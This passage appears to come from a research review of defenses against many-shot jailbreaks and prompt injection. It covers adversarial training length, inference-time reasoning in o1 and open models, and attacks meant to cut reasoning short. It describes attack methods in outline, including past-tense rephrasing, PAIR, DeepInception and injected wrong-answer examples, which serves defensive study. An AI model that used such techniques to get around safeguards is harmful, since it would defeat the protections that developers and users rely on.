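One of the paper's authors replied that the probe's direction measures an internal role signal that nobody has isolated, and was never meant to be the cause. The author thinks the prompt-injection experiment is better evidence, because the injected command stayed the same and only the text presenting it changed. They concede that rewriting an attack in plain language changes many things at once.

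The reply is reasonable, but stating a command's source could raise the probe's score and independently make the command more persuasive. The strongest evidence against this objection is that higher scores predicted more success even among presentations that all named the user as the source.

The dispute matters for role vectors because the every-layer version overwrites only two directions in the model's activity. If style acts mostly through other directions, as Mogford's 95% figure suggests, the invented answers could keep most of their influence even if every token is labeled correctly.

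### Training on short attacks

One possible explanation for the conflicting fine-tuning results is the length of the training attacks, which was at most 10 shots for Claude 2 and 65 for Llama. Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks* that the required length of training attacks grows only with the square root of the length of the attack the model must resist.

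The result concerns adversarial suffixes, not example dialogues. The proof uses a much simpler system, a one-layer attention model without the usual nonlinear steps. It reads N clean examples of a linear relationship and M altered ones, then predicts the answer to a new question. After training on attacks with M_train altered examples, its error against M_test of them is at most

O(d) + O(d²/N) + O(N²·M_test²/M_train⁴)

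where d is the number of values in each input and O(·) leaves out constant factors. The last term depends on the ratio √M_test/M_train, raised to the fourth power. Doubling the training length therefore allows attacks four times as long with no increase in the bound.

The proof assumes that training continues until it converges, that each alteration is limited in size, and that the altered examples don't greatly outnumber the clean ones. Because the result is an upper limit with unknown constants, it can't show that training on 10 examples protects against 100.

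Fu and colleagues trained five open models on suffixes of 5 to 50 tokens and tested them on suffixes of 5 to 120. When training and testing used the same optimization method, the correlation between the ratio and the success rate was above 0.7 for every model. Training on 20-token suffixes cut the success rate by at least 30% for suffixes of up to 120 tokens.

The correlation supports the practical claim that training on short attacks helps defend against longer ones. It is weaker evidence for the square root, because other ratios that rise with test length and fall with training length could also correlate well. The correlation was often weak for suffixes produced by other methods, in some cases because training had already stopped nearly every attack.

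### From suffixes to example dialogues

The theorem transfers poorly to many-shot jailbreaking. The more exact bound behind it depends on the attack's length mainly through the factor (M/(N + M))², the square of the altered examples' share of the prompt.

| Altered examples | Factor with 1,000 clean examples | Factor with 10 clean examples |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0001 | 0.25 |
| 100 | 0.008 | 0.83 |
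| 1,000 | 0.25 | 0.98 |

The square-root rule comes from the first column, where altered examples are rare and the factor grows roughly with the square of their number. A many-shot prompt is closer to the case in the second column, or an extreme version of it, because nearly all its examples are harmful from the start. In that case the factor soon levels out, but Claude 2.0's compliance kept rising up to 205 shots. The theorem therefore doesn't account for what makes additional dialogues effective.

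The attacks also differ in that the theorem's attacker changes the inputs but not the answers, while a many-shot prompt pairs ordinary-looking questions with bad answers. Together, these examples give the model a consistent behavior to copy.

In Fu and colleagues' experiments, the effect of training length evidently depended on the attack. PAIR, which doesn't use suffixes but has another model rewrite the request until it works, succeeded 84% of the time against Vicuna 7B before training. Training on 5-token suffixes reduced this to 53%, but training on 50-token suffixes gave no further protection, leaving it at 55%. DeepInception, which also doesn't use suffixes, fell from 76% to zero on the same model once the training suffixes reached 20 tokens.

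The theorem does not resolve the conflict between the fine-tuning studies either. If one shot counted as one altered example and the hidden constants were 1, training on 10 shots would be enough to defend against 100-shot attacks. The Claude 2 tests stopped at 30 shots, and the slope persisted. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which limits a model's error but not the exponent.

Fu and colleagues measured success rates and did not estimate an exponent or an offset. Their training lowered scores on a test of general instruction-following, and they did not test in-context learning on harmless tasks.

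### Reasoning before answering

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before answering. In principle, it can use these steps to identify a long run of examples in the prompt and evaluate whether to follow them. Without changing the model's weights, developers can let it reason for longer, which increases inference-time compute, the computation used while answering.

Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, tested many-shot attacks on o1-preview and o1-mini, two early reasoning models from OpenAI, using arithmetic and harder mathematics problems. The prompt told the model to ignore everything between two markers, and the attacker filled that space with examples of wrong answers. Depending on the version, the attacker wanted the model to answer 42, add 1 to the correct answer or multiply the correct answer by 7.

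Longer attacks succeeded more often, but at any fixed attack length, the success rate fell toward zero as the model reasoned for longer. For the multiplication attack, the success rate first rose with a little more reasoning before it fell. The researchers think that a model with very little reasoning couldn't carry out the attacker's pattern. In a published transcript from a 22-shot attack, the model writes that the examples all lead to 42 and that it should ignore them, then calculates the real product.

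The results on harmful requests were less clear. Many-shot attacks succeeded less than 5% of the time on direct requests and up to 25% when the researchers put the requests in the past tense. More reasoning did not clearly reduce the higher rate. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to ambiguity, since the grader counted some answers as harmful that contained only general information. That explanation is plausible for the examples they show, but the results still provide little evidence that reasoning stops many-shot attacks on harmful requests.

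The mathematics tests also gave the model an instruction that identified the untrusted text, an advantage it doesn't have in an ordinary many-shot attack. The researchers say their work doesn't address whether a model can divide its context into separate parts or knows which rules apply. Reasoning may therefore help mainly after the authorship problem is solved.

An attacker can also try to make the model reason less. The researchers tested 64-shot prompts designed to do this, which were considerably more effective than standard many-shot prompts against o1-mini, but less so against o1-preview. A developer could watch for unusually short reasoning. At most settings, attacks also succeeded more often in the 5% of cases with the longest reasoning than in typical cases.

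### What a reasoning model's success rate leaves out

Zaremba and colleagues reported success rates at different attack lengths but no exponent or offset, so their results can't show whether reasoning changes the exponent, the offset or both.

The NLL is also harder to measure in a reasoning model. The probability of a harmful answer a to a prompt x is a sum over every possible chain of reasoning r:

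P(a | x) = Σᵣ P(r | x)·P(a | x, r)

Researchers can't compute this sum in full, so they sample chains and average the results. Suppose one chain in 10,000 leads the model to comply, and nearly all the probability of a harmful answer comes from those chains. A sample of 100 chains would miss them 99% of the time and make the model look much safer than it is. When failures are rare, estimating the curve therefore has the same problem as counting successful attacks.

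The experiments also don't show whether a model that uses reasoning to avoid following harmful examples would still follow useful ones, because ignoring the examples was always correct in the mathematics tests. Reasoning may preserve harmless in-context learning, since it leaves the weights unchanged and OpenAI found that longer reasoning generally improves performance.

### Later tests of reasoning models

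Longer reasoning also helped open models on some tasks but not others. In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) varied the reasoning of 12 open models from 100 to 16,000 tokens. When prompts explicitly told the models not to follow injected instructions, the share that QwQ-32B ignored rose from about 35% to 75% with more reasoning. On direct harmful requests, more reasoning made little difference, and Qwen3 8B refused about 70% at every length.

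The same study found that longer reasoning carries a risk when attackers can read it. Each added token could introduce harmful text, even if the final answer is a refusal. If, for illustration, each token had a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing so, the chance of harmful text appearing would be 1% over 100 tokens and 80% over 16,000. In the tests on harmful requests, the share of cases with safe reasoning fell by 20 to 40 percentage points as the reasoning grew longer.

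Comparisons between different models show a smaller benefit. Across 35 kinds of attack, *Weakest Link in the Chain* (2025) reports an average success rate of 42.5% against reasoning models and 45.5% against comparable models without reasoning. An average over so many attacks is a poor guide to any one of them. Chen and colleagues report a rate of about 10% for many-shot attacks on undefended Gemini 2.5 Pro, which also reasons before answering, but their result doesn't separate the effect of reasoning from that of safety training.

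Reasoning may work best in a model that training has already made more resistant. McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Get RICH or Die Scaling*, tested this with images altered to make models produce a chosen sentence. They measured the attacker's loss, which, like NLL, is higher when the target text is less likely. Adding an instruction to disregard text in the image raised the loss from 12.4 to 21.1 in the model with the most training against such images. The loss rose only from 7.0 to 7.2 in a model with moderate training, and the attack succeeded in a model with no such training.

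They found the same pattern in other experiments, where they gave models more inference-time compute. They argue that a model can't apply a safety instruction to an input so unfamiliar that it can no longer follow instructions at all. Many-shot prompts are readable text, so that obstacle may not arise. But the findings suggest that reasoning and training on attacks could reinforce each other. Zaremba and colleagues did not test this combination because they deliberately left out training on attacks.
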